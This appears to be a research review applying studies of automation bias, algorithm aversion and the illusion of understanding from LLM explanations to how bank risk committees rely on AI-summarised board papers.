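A trial with doctors bears on whether professional experience or a course on AI would protect directors from over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the randomised trial, which took place in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

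Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, of which three contained errors in the flawed-advice group. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about twice as large.

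The course did not make the doctors immune to automation bias, and whether it helped is unknown because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how many doctors would have reached the right diagnosis alone. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did have such a group, and its doctors averaged 42.6%, against 71.4% for those with an LLM. The cases in the two trials may have differed in difficulty, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that advice with errors in half the cases could still have been better than none.

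Long experience partly protects people against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

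Of these experiments, the doctors' trial most resembles a risk committee's work because professionals read written advice on a case with serious stakes. But each doctor decided alone, about invented patients, in a field they had trained in. A director with a background in retail may know far less about property lending than a doctor knows about diagnosis.

### Algorithm aversion

People can also rely on AI too little. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms them. A risk committee would show this tendency if members dismissed a loan-default model's warning about a property developer because the model had wrongly flagged a sound borrower the year before.

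Medical trials have found under-reliance too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to an LLM did not significantly improve American doctors' diagnoses, although the LLM alone scored higher than the doctors. In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors with the LLM did far better than those without it, but the LLM alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

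Telling members to distrust the AI may reduce automation bias, but it can also make their decisions less accurate. In Dell'Acqua's model, people who underestimate an AI keep checking it and therefore catch its errors, but this result depends on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth. His recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so those who replaced the judgement of an AI that was 85% accurate with their own would usually have lost accuracy.

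A general warning about an AI's recommendations makes people follow fewer of the wrong ones, but also fewer of the right ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the warning lowers both rates by ten percentage points, overall accuracy falls by eight points because people reject more right recommendations, and rises by only two because they reject more wrong ones. The bank may still benefit when the AI recommends approving a loan, because bad loans are expensive. But when the AI recommends refusing one, the same suspicion leads committee members to dismiss sound advice.

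Committee members need to know which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors in which information on the AI's general accuracy, together with a reliability rating for each recommendation, raised scores by 7.6 points.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to disregard or override the output. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI critically and were free to ignore its output, but the errors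 still misled them. A system could therefore meet these requirements without preventing the bias.

The Act, passed in 2024, originally applied these duties to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, starting on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the starting date depends on that amendment.

Most risk committee tools fall outside Article 14. In finance, Annex III covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not list summaries of board papers or dashboard commentary. It also does not cover a model that rates a property company, although it could cover one that rates a developer who borrows in his own name. A bank's credit-scoring system for consumers is high-risk, but the duty to oversee it falls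 on the staff the bank assigns. The risk committee usually sees only a quarterly report on the results, and an AI summary of that report would not be high-risk merely because the scoring system is.

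## Feeling informed and being informed

Perceived understanding is how well a person believes they understand something, rather than how well a test shows they do. A committee member who has read the AI explanation of the developer's loan may feel that she follows the model's reasoning. Right or wrong, a member who thinks she understands has little reason to ask the chief risk officer another question.

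Researchers usually measure the feeling of understanding with a rating, such as how far people agree with "I understand how the model works". To test whether people do understand, researchers ask them to explain step by step how the model works, or to predict how it will respond to a change, and then score the answers. They can also ask people to rate themselves again after the attempt. A lower second rating means people have discovered a gap in their knowledge, but the rating misses gaps they don't notice. A committee member who writes a fluent but wrong explanation may rate herself as highly as before.

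### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. For four of the items, they then wrote out the chain of causes, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and later researchers found it in experts as well as novices.

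People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who has forgotten a capital city notices at once, but a person can use a zip for forty years without noticing that she can't explain how the teeth lock. A board pack contains both facts and mechanisms. A committee member will usually know whether she remembers that property lending stands at 96% of its limit. She is more likely to overrate her understanding of why falling rents made the model raise its estimate of default.

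People may overrate their understanding partly because of how the question is worded. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, and that English uses "How does this work?" to ask about both. A director who says in a survey that she understands the bank's default model may mean that she knows what a red rating is for.

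AI could strengthen the illusion of understanding. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source. The prediction is reasonable, but experiments on AI summaries only partly support it.

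### More information, more confidence

Long before AI, psychologists found that extra information can raise confidence without raising accuracy. In 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a case history of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about him. From the first instalment to the last, their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Paul Slovic found much the same in the early 1970s with eight experienced racing handicappers, who predicted the results of past races from 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 pieces of information about the horses. They grew more confident with each addition, but their predictions were about as accurate with 5 pieces as with 40.

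These results count against the raw board pack as much as against AI. A diligent director who reads all 220 pages may become more confident without being right more often. But Oskamp's extra pages may have held little that helped with his questions, whereas a director who reads to page 190 of a board pack may find a warning that should change her vote.

### Learning from a summary

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun's *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* compared learning from LLM summaries with learning from ordinary web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less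 time learning, put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Across the experiments, people who read summaries also wrote shorter advice that was more similar to one another's.

The second experiment, with 1,979 people, is closer to a committee's choice between a summary and the papers. Everyone received the same results, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, but those who received the summary still gave shallower advice. In a further experiment, 1,501 people who did not know where the advice came from rated the LLM group's advice as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). Adding web links to the summaries did not help much, because people who already had a summary rarely went on to the sources, as Melumad explains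 in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. Committee members may likewise rarely open the underlying papers, even if a board pack links each line of an AI summary to its source.

However, people who read the summaries also *reported* learning fewer new things. They seem to have known less and to have been at least partly aware of it, which is the opposite of an illusion of understanding. Melumad and Yun also judged depth of knowledge from participants' written advice and self-reports, so short advice may reflect low effort in writing rather than ignorance. A director who knows she has only skimmed a subject can still ask about it, so the risk is greater when the material makes her feel well prepared.

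*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study of undergraduates that comes closer to that case. Students who used ChatGPT reported significantly more mental engagement with their work but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods. Feeling engaged is not quite the same as feeling that one understands, though.

### Saying "I don't know"

A risk committee that doesn't know enough to decide can send the developer's request back and ask for the leases. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes individuals less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an LLM. The researchers had chosen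 questions that the LLM nearly always got wrong, so its accuracy could not justify following it.

In the second experiment, 44% of responses from people without AI were "I don't know" or equivalent, compared with 3% from people who could consult it. The last three experiments also varied whether people gained $0.10 for a right answer and lost $0.10 for a wrong one. They neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

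| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: AI on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third: money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth: AI on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth: money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth: AI shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
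| Fifth: money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People who had the AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, so some of them must have replaced an answer they knew, or could have reached, with the AI's wrong one. Having money at stake made them more careful, but the published shares from the fourth experiment imply that they still lost about six cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without AI. The fifth experiment is the most relevant to a board pack, because its participants received the advice without requesting it, just as members receive the summary on the first page.

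The third experiment also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% of answers right, so their average confidence closely matched their accuracy if the scale is read as a percentage. People with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. Confidence may have been low without AI partly because people who decline to answer report little confidence. But even if they reported zero confidence every time they declined, their confidence in their other answers would have averaged only about 36.

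The AI's answers were wrong very often, and Marcoccia and colleagues accept that people might still decline to answer more often if it were usually right. But declining less often would then mostly be an improvement. The study also tested answers about films, given without reasons. It suggests that an AI answer can remove the hesitation that would otherwise lead committee members to postpone an item, and that this will do harm when the answer is wrong.

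### Ratings of understanding

The clearest evidence that LLM explanations raise perceived understanding comes from *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026). In the study, 128 people saw charts of how seven AI models, including one on credit risk, had reached their results. Everyone saw each chart with and without an LLM explanation. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" averaged 3.61 without the explanations and 3.96 with them. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

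The experiment used a single self-rating and did not test understanding with comprehension questions or errors to find. Truss and colleagues say their results are consistent with the explanations either creating an illusion of understanding or truly helping. There is some reason to doubt that they helped, because people spent only about 5% longer on a page when it also included a six-part explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. They must have skimmed the text or read it instead of studying the chart.

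The wording may also have raised trust directly. The researchers had told the LLM to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its explanation of a factory inspection chart included the statement that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Of the seven scenarios, this one produced the largest rise in perceived understanding. Management's explanations in a board pack could easily contain similar selling points.

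Two experiments by Cohen and colleagues show that people can rate their understanding highly whether they perform well or poorly. Students who saw LLM explanations rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5 on visual puzzles and 4.40 on law-school admission questions. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 16% of the time on the puzzles and 48% on the admission questions. Other students saw the AI's probability for each option instead. Their ratings were 4.21 and 3.26, but they recovered from the AI's errors about equally often on both tasks, at 38% and 35%. Each group had only 20 students, and the tasks differed in many ways. On each task, students recovered from more errors with the material they rated higher, so a manager who had only the ratings would have picked the better one. But she could not have judged from the ratings how much protection it gave, because students rated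 the LLM explanations above 4 on both tasks, even though they recovered from errors three times as often on the admission questions.

### Does an explanation raise confidence?

The evidence that explanations raise people's confidence in their decisions is weaker than the evidence that they raise perceived understanding. Among the 27 students who solved visual puzzles in stages, confidence rose but accuracy did not, while other experiments found no rise in confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people took advice from an AI that gave one of two kinds of explanation or none. Average confidence in all three groups was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations led people to rely on the AI more but did not meaningfully change their calibration.

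*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) also found no significant change in people's confidence or in how much advice they accepted, although they welcomed the explanations. But eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. This would be a problem for a risk committee even if its members felt no more confident, because a member who spends more time on the explanation of a default estimate has less time for the rent figures behind it.

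Another experiment, in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), tested whether an explanation's content matters, using two LLMs as readers in place of people. The LLMs judged how far off a model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use would be. They were given either no explanation, the explanation written for that forecast, or one written for a different week.

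| What the LLM read | Accuracy | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The right explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| An explanation of a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The wrong explanation raised confidence nearly as much as the right one, though its effect was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). In another of their experiments, most of the rise in confidence came from the extra figures the LLMs received before any prose, much as Oskamp's readers became more confident with each instalment.

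LLMs are not people, so this only hints at how directors would react. It is more relevant to a director who pastes the pack into a chatbot and asks whether the explanation is sound. Lukassen and colleagues cite work by Shymanski, Brue and Sen in which human users found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones.

### Understanding a model and knowing whether it is right

LLM explanations can also produce real understanding. Many start from SHAP, a method that splits a prediction into each input's contribution. Suppose the average borrower has a 6% chance of default, and the model puts the developer at 25%. SHAP might break the 19-point difference into 11 points added for falling rents, 10 added for the loan due in spring, and 2 subtracted for the developer's long record with the bank. Few directors would want to read a chart of twenty such inputs. In *Tell me a story!* (2025), David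 Martens and colleagues had an LLM turn such figures into short stories. In a credit-scoring test, people who read the stories answered comprehension questions correctly more often than people who saw only the SHAP values.

This is better evidence of understanding than a self-rating, and it does not conflict with the experiments in which explanations left accuracy unchanged. The comprehension questions were about how the model had reached its result, but a decision about the loan depends on whether the result is right. The developer's contributions add up to 25% whether or not the rent figures are correct, so a member could follow every step of the reasoning and still approve or refuse the loan on false information.

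Lukassen and colleagues falsified recent electricity figures so that they were low in cold weeks and high in warm weeks, ran a forecasting model on them, and had an LLM explain the forecasts. The explanations accurately described what the model had done with the false figures. LLM readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. On forecasts from genuine figures, the explanations made little difference.

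People seem ready to treat understanding as a sign that the model is right. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, participants whose perceived understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust in the prediction, and this link accounted for nearly all of the average rise in trust. Yet participants could not check any of the predictions. A clear explanation gives good grounds for trust only if it lets the reader check something, for example by naming the tenants whose rents have fallen.

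### Two questions for a committee member

A member can test her own understanding before the meeting by closing the pack and answering two questions in writing. The first is what would change the recommendation. A useful answer is a prediction, such as "If the largest tenant renews its lease, the estimate should fall below 15% and the model should recommend approval." The chief risk officer can test it by running the model with that change. An answer such as "Rents are falling" can't be tested this way because it only repeats the explanation.

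Reading an explanation does not guarantee that she can do this. Lukassen and colleagues tested their LLM readers in a similar way, changing the three most influential inputs and asking whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. The readers were right 53% of the time with the SHAP values alone and 58% when they also had an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

The other question is what the summary omitted. She cannot answer it from the summary, so she has to open the papers and compare at least one appendix with the summary's account of it. If she cannot name anything the summary left out of 220 pages, she has probably not looked. She also has to ask management what it kept out of the pack, because she cannot learn that from the papers. Like the people who tried to explain a zip, she may rate her understanding lower afterwards, but she will still have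 time to question the chief risk officer before the vote.

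## Experiments on recommendations with and without explanations

Suppose a bank wants to know whether LLM-written explanations improve its lending decisions or only make its staff feel that they understand the decisions. It could take several hundred old loan files whose outcomes it knows and divide its credit staff at random into three groups. The first group would judge the files without AI, the second would also see the AI's recommendation to approve or refuse, and the third would see the same recommendation with a narrative explanation.

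If staff were right on 60% of the files without AI, 70% with the recommendation alone and 68% with the explanation added, the recommendation would have raised accuracy by ten percentage points and the explanation would have lowered it by two. A bank that compared only the explained recommendation with no AI would see an eight-point gain and might credit the explanation for it. If it compared only the two AI versions, it would learn that the explanation did not help, but not whether its staff did better with AI than without it.

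The staff without AI also provide a baseline for reliance. They will often reach the same conclusion as the AI without seeing its recommendation, because both are looking at the same falling rents. Only agreement above that level shows that people followed the AI. Researchers still have to score agreement with right and wrong recommendations separately.

### Explanations before LLMs

Most early explanations of AI output were lists of the factors or rules behind a prediction, or highlighted words or parts of an image, rather than prose. In 2022, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments on such explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports that they found explanations often did not improve decisions beyond what the prediction alone achieved. Similarly, Alufaisan and colleagues found in 2021 that an AI's predictions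 made people considerably more accurate, but adding explanations did not raise their accuracy further.

ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether explanations help people correct a biased AI. The AI predicted from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and participants could override it. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, and others saw words related to gender highlighted. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when they saw the gender words, but those overrides were no more accurate. Neither kind of explanation made participants more accurate than having no explanation.

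People who saw the job-related words often assumed that the AI had no gender bias. The choice of words changed how suspicious people were, but not how well they could tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Management makes a similar choice when it decides whether the explanation of a developer's rating should emphasize falling rents or the developer's long record with the bank.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, found 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported a positive effect, six a mixed one, four none and one a negative one. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and its meaning depends on whether each study compared AI with explanations to AI without them or to no AI at all. Still, there are too many positive results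 to dismiss, and the benefit of an explanation probably depends on whether it gives readers something they can check.

### The MIT Solve trial

The experiment closest to a committee's screening work took place at MIT Solve, a platform that runs annual challenges for social entrepreneurs with up to $1 million in funding. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals from the platform's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The researchers counted 72 evaluators as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 came from the wider community.

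The evaluators decided whether each proposal met a minimum standard and should advance. Their checklist combined objective criteria, which concern facts, with subjective ones, which call for an opinion. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and, when it recommended failing one, named the criteria that led to that recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

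Lane and colleagues have written up the trial at least three times, and the 2024 version is mainly about how evaluators used the advice. Those with AI were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without. On subjective criteria, they followed explained recommendations 12 points more often than unexplained ones, but on objective criteria the explanation made no significant difference. The AI's reasons may carry more weight on subjective criteria because an evaluator can look up whether an applicant has a working prototype but has nothing similar to consult on whether an idea is original. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

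*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) compares the quality of decisions made without AI, with AI recommendations alone, and with both recommendations and explanations. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when rejecting proposals. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI, but the group with explanations did no better than the one without them. People followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria.

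The latest version, from 2026, is less favourable to explanations. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which summarises it, recommendations alone improved decisions compared with no AI, while explained recommendations did not. Explanations increased compliance more when the AI recommended rejection than when it recommended acceptance, and they did not help evaluators tell the AI's right judgements from its wrong ones. Evaluators who received explanations also engaged less with the proposals. They were less likely to override the AI even when doing so would have improved the decision, and this effect was strongest in borderline cases.

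The explanations therefore "substantially" increased wrongful rejections, according to the 2026 version, as quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). A rejection was wrongful if an independent expert panel would have advanced the proposal. The bank's equivalent would be refusing the developer's loan without having read the signed leases in the appendix. A member who reads only "refuse" may go looking for leases, but a fluent paragraph on falling rents would already give that member a reason to refuse.

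*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the 2026 version by the technology company Okoone, reports that evaluators without AI agreed with the AI's recommendations 54% of the time without seeing them, while both AI groups agreed about 75% of the time. About 21 percentage points of the AI groups' agreement therefore reflect the AI's influence. Because the two AI groups agreed at similar rates, explanations can have raised overall agreement only slightly, and they mattered mainly by changing which recommendations people followed.

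### How firm are these results?

The 2025 and 2026 versions describe the same trial but conflict on one important result. In the 2025 version, evaluators with explained recommendations outperformed those without AI, and in the 2026 version they did not. Both versions report that explanations did not improve on recommendations alone, and that finding is fairly secure. The stronger claim, that explanations cancelled the benefit of the recommendation, depends on how the researchers analysed the data. It also doesn't follow from one AI group showing a significant gain and the other not, because the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

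The trial was also smaller than the researchers seem to have planned. A registration at Innovation Growth Lab, apparently for this trial, mentions around 400 participants. It also lists evaluators' confidence as an outcome, but the 2024 and 2025 abstracts include no results on whether explanations made evaluators more confident.

According to Okoone, the study used the opinions of four experts to judge the quality of proposals. A "wrongful" rejection is therefore one that the panel disagreed with, and the panel is probably least reliable on borderline proposals, where explanations had the greatest effect. Some evaluators marked as wrong may have seen a flaw that the experts missed. But this uncertainty applies to every group, and it is hard to see why the panel would have been unfair only to evaluators who read explanations.

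A bank might welcome a push towards rejection, since bad loans cost it far more than lost customers. According to Okoone, Lane and colleagues suggest that explanations could support suitably cautious decisions in compliance screening and fraud detection.

But a risk committee also receives recommendations to do nothing, such as waiting another quarter before responding to late payments. Turning down a proposal at MIT Solve was cautious and also left things as they were, so the trial cannot show which of these drew the evaluators. Explanations might make a risk committee more careful if the evaluators were drawn to caution, or slower to act on a warning if they were drawn to the easier course of changing nothing.

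MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* has since described a screening tool that relies less on firm verdicts. The tool estimated each proposal's chance of advancing and then sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review".

### Neutral and persuasive explanations

In a May 2026 paper, Laura Marusich and colleagues tested whether it matters how persuasive an explanation is. They recruited 320 people online to predict either whether an adult earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil would pass a course. For each case, participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw the prediction without an explanation. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After six practice cases, everyone judged 20 people and learned after each one whether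 they had been right.

The researchers had expected persuasive explanations to raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (*p* = 0.44). Reliance did, but only the neutral explanation clearly increased it compared with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). The increase with mild persuasion was not quite significant, and extreme persuasion had less effect, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Removing persuasive language from a bank's AI commentary would therefore not necessarily reduce over-reliance.

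Marusich and colleagues then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, so they had some ability to tell them apart. With explanations, they followed both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance.

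The lack of a significant change in accuracy does not rule out a small one. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and explanations lead people to follow five more in every hundred of its right predictions and five more in every hundred of its wrong ones. Accuracy then rises by only two percentage points. An experiment with 80 people per condition could easily miss a gain that small, or a similar loss.

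Persuasive explanations may have had other drawbacks. About 30% of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, as were 31% of those who also saw a neutral explanation, compared with 23% and 24% for the two persuasive versions. These differences could be due to chance. People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive version. The experiment had no group without AI, so it shows what explanations add to a prediction but not whether the prediction itself was useful.

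### Skin diagnosis by lay people

The largest of these studies, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tests people who know the subject separately from people who do not, in one experiment with 153 primary care physicians and another with 623 members of the public. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

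The lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a skin cancer. They judged each one both with and without AI. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

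The researchers gave GPT-4V the image and another model's diagnosis and told it to give reasons for that diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. A bank does much the same when it has a statistical model estimate the developer's risk of default and an LLM write the commentary.

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% of the time with it. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, with each kind of AI help.

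| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With an LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

LLM explanations produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The additional loss compared with the prediction alone was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.035). The overall advantage was not significant and depended on the AI being right on ten of the twelve images.

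Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If both kinds of error are equally serious, these figures imply that the explanation improves decisions when the AI is right more than roughly 58% of the time. If following a wrong recommendation is ten times as serious as rejecting a right one, as it might be when the AI recommends approving a loan, the threshold rises to roughly 93%. Both estimates assume that people would react to explanations in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, which nobody has tested here.

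Lay people were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, low-quality LLM explanations still improved people's accuracy more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did. Few LLM explanations contained anything invented. More often, the LLM applied real criteria to ambiguous features, for example by describing a harmless but irregular mole as having mismatched halves.

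AI help raised lay people's confidence by only about 1.5%. But when the AI was wrong, LLM explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people were more confident in their wrong answers when an LLM helped them.

### Skin diagnosis by physicians

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, the first diagnosis they entered was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised that by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 with an LLM explanation. That difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27), although Zewe writes that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

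Wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. Consistent with this, the 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

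The evidence for this resilience is weaker than it seems, because physicians who were right about one time in nine on their own had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without lowering her score.

The physicians also resisted a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help their first diagnosis was right in only about a third. They often seem to have listed the AI's diagnosis second or third, since the right answer was among their three diagnoses about 60% of the time. A risk committee that has to approve or refuse cannot hedge this way.

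LLM explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, who became better at knowing which of their diagnoses to trust, even when the AI was wrong. Their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy without AI (a correlation of 0.08) but moderately related to it with LLM explanations (0.49). Their confidence also rose slightly.

Explanations can also raise confidence without clearly improving performance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more with explanations than with conventional AI. Xu and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant difference in diagnostic performance.

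### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants in each dermatology experiment judged the image before they saw the AI's answer. The other half saw the answer together with the image, made a decision, and then decided again with the answer hidden. The accuracy of final decisions did not differ significantly between the two orders, either for lay people (*p* = 0.65) or for physicians (*p* = 0.57).

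Xu and colleagues nevertheless warn that seeing the AI first makes people more deferential, meaning that they gave right answers only on images where the AI was right. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 points higher when the AI came first, which could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with LLM explanations, but that is only about four people, since the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups.

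The measure also counts physicians as deferential if they reject the AI's wrong diagnosis but cannot find the right one. This must have happened often on a task this hard, and it may help explain why participants counted as deferential scored lower before they saw any AI advice. Anchoring is still a good reason to expect the order to matter, but this study provides little direct evidence that the order changes how many decisions are right.

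### How close is this to a risk committee?

All three research teams used versions of GPT-4, which is much less capable than current models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so people gain more by following them, but the mistakes these models still make may come with more convincing arguments. Marusich and colleagues generated new explanations with more recent models and found them similar enough to the originals to expect similar results, but did not test them on people.

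Marusich's participants earned $5 for a task that most finished within 20 minutes. Directors have more time for each decision and far more at stake, and they can question the chief risk officer. But the participants had immediate feedback, which committees lack, and explanations still did not measurably improve their accuracy.

The same director may resemble the physicians in the dermatology experiment on one agenda item and the lay people on another. A former head of lending may check the explanation of the developer's rating against what she knows about rents and refinancing, as a physician would, but read the explanation of a cyber-security rating as a lay person. Her seniority doesn't give her the knowledge to notice a plausible mistake in the second explanation.

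*Innovating with Generative AI* suggests that the cleanest solution in screening is to withhold the AI's reasons. Risk committees would find this hard, because directors who rely on advice are supposed to assess it independently, and a bare "refuse" gives them little to assess. Participants who saw a recommendation without reasons still had the whole proposal, the table of facts or the photograph, so the experiments do not show that people decide better with less information. A committee that received only a recommendation, without any papers, would be worse informed than any group in these studies.

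## When an explanation helps a reader catch an error

The experiments described so far mostly compare average accuracy with and without explanations. They say less about what it would take for an explanation to expose a mistake, such as a wrong rating of the developer. The case for expecting this rests on four premises:

1. The explanation states the real grounds of the output.
2. The reader can tell good grounds from bad.
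3. Checking the explanation costs less than doing the task afresh.
4. The reader does check.

An argument that depends on four premises can be unreliable even if each premise is fairly reliable. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41%.

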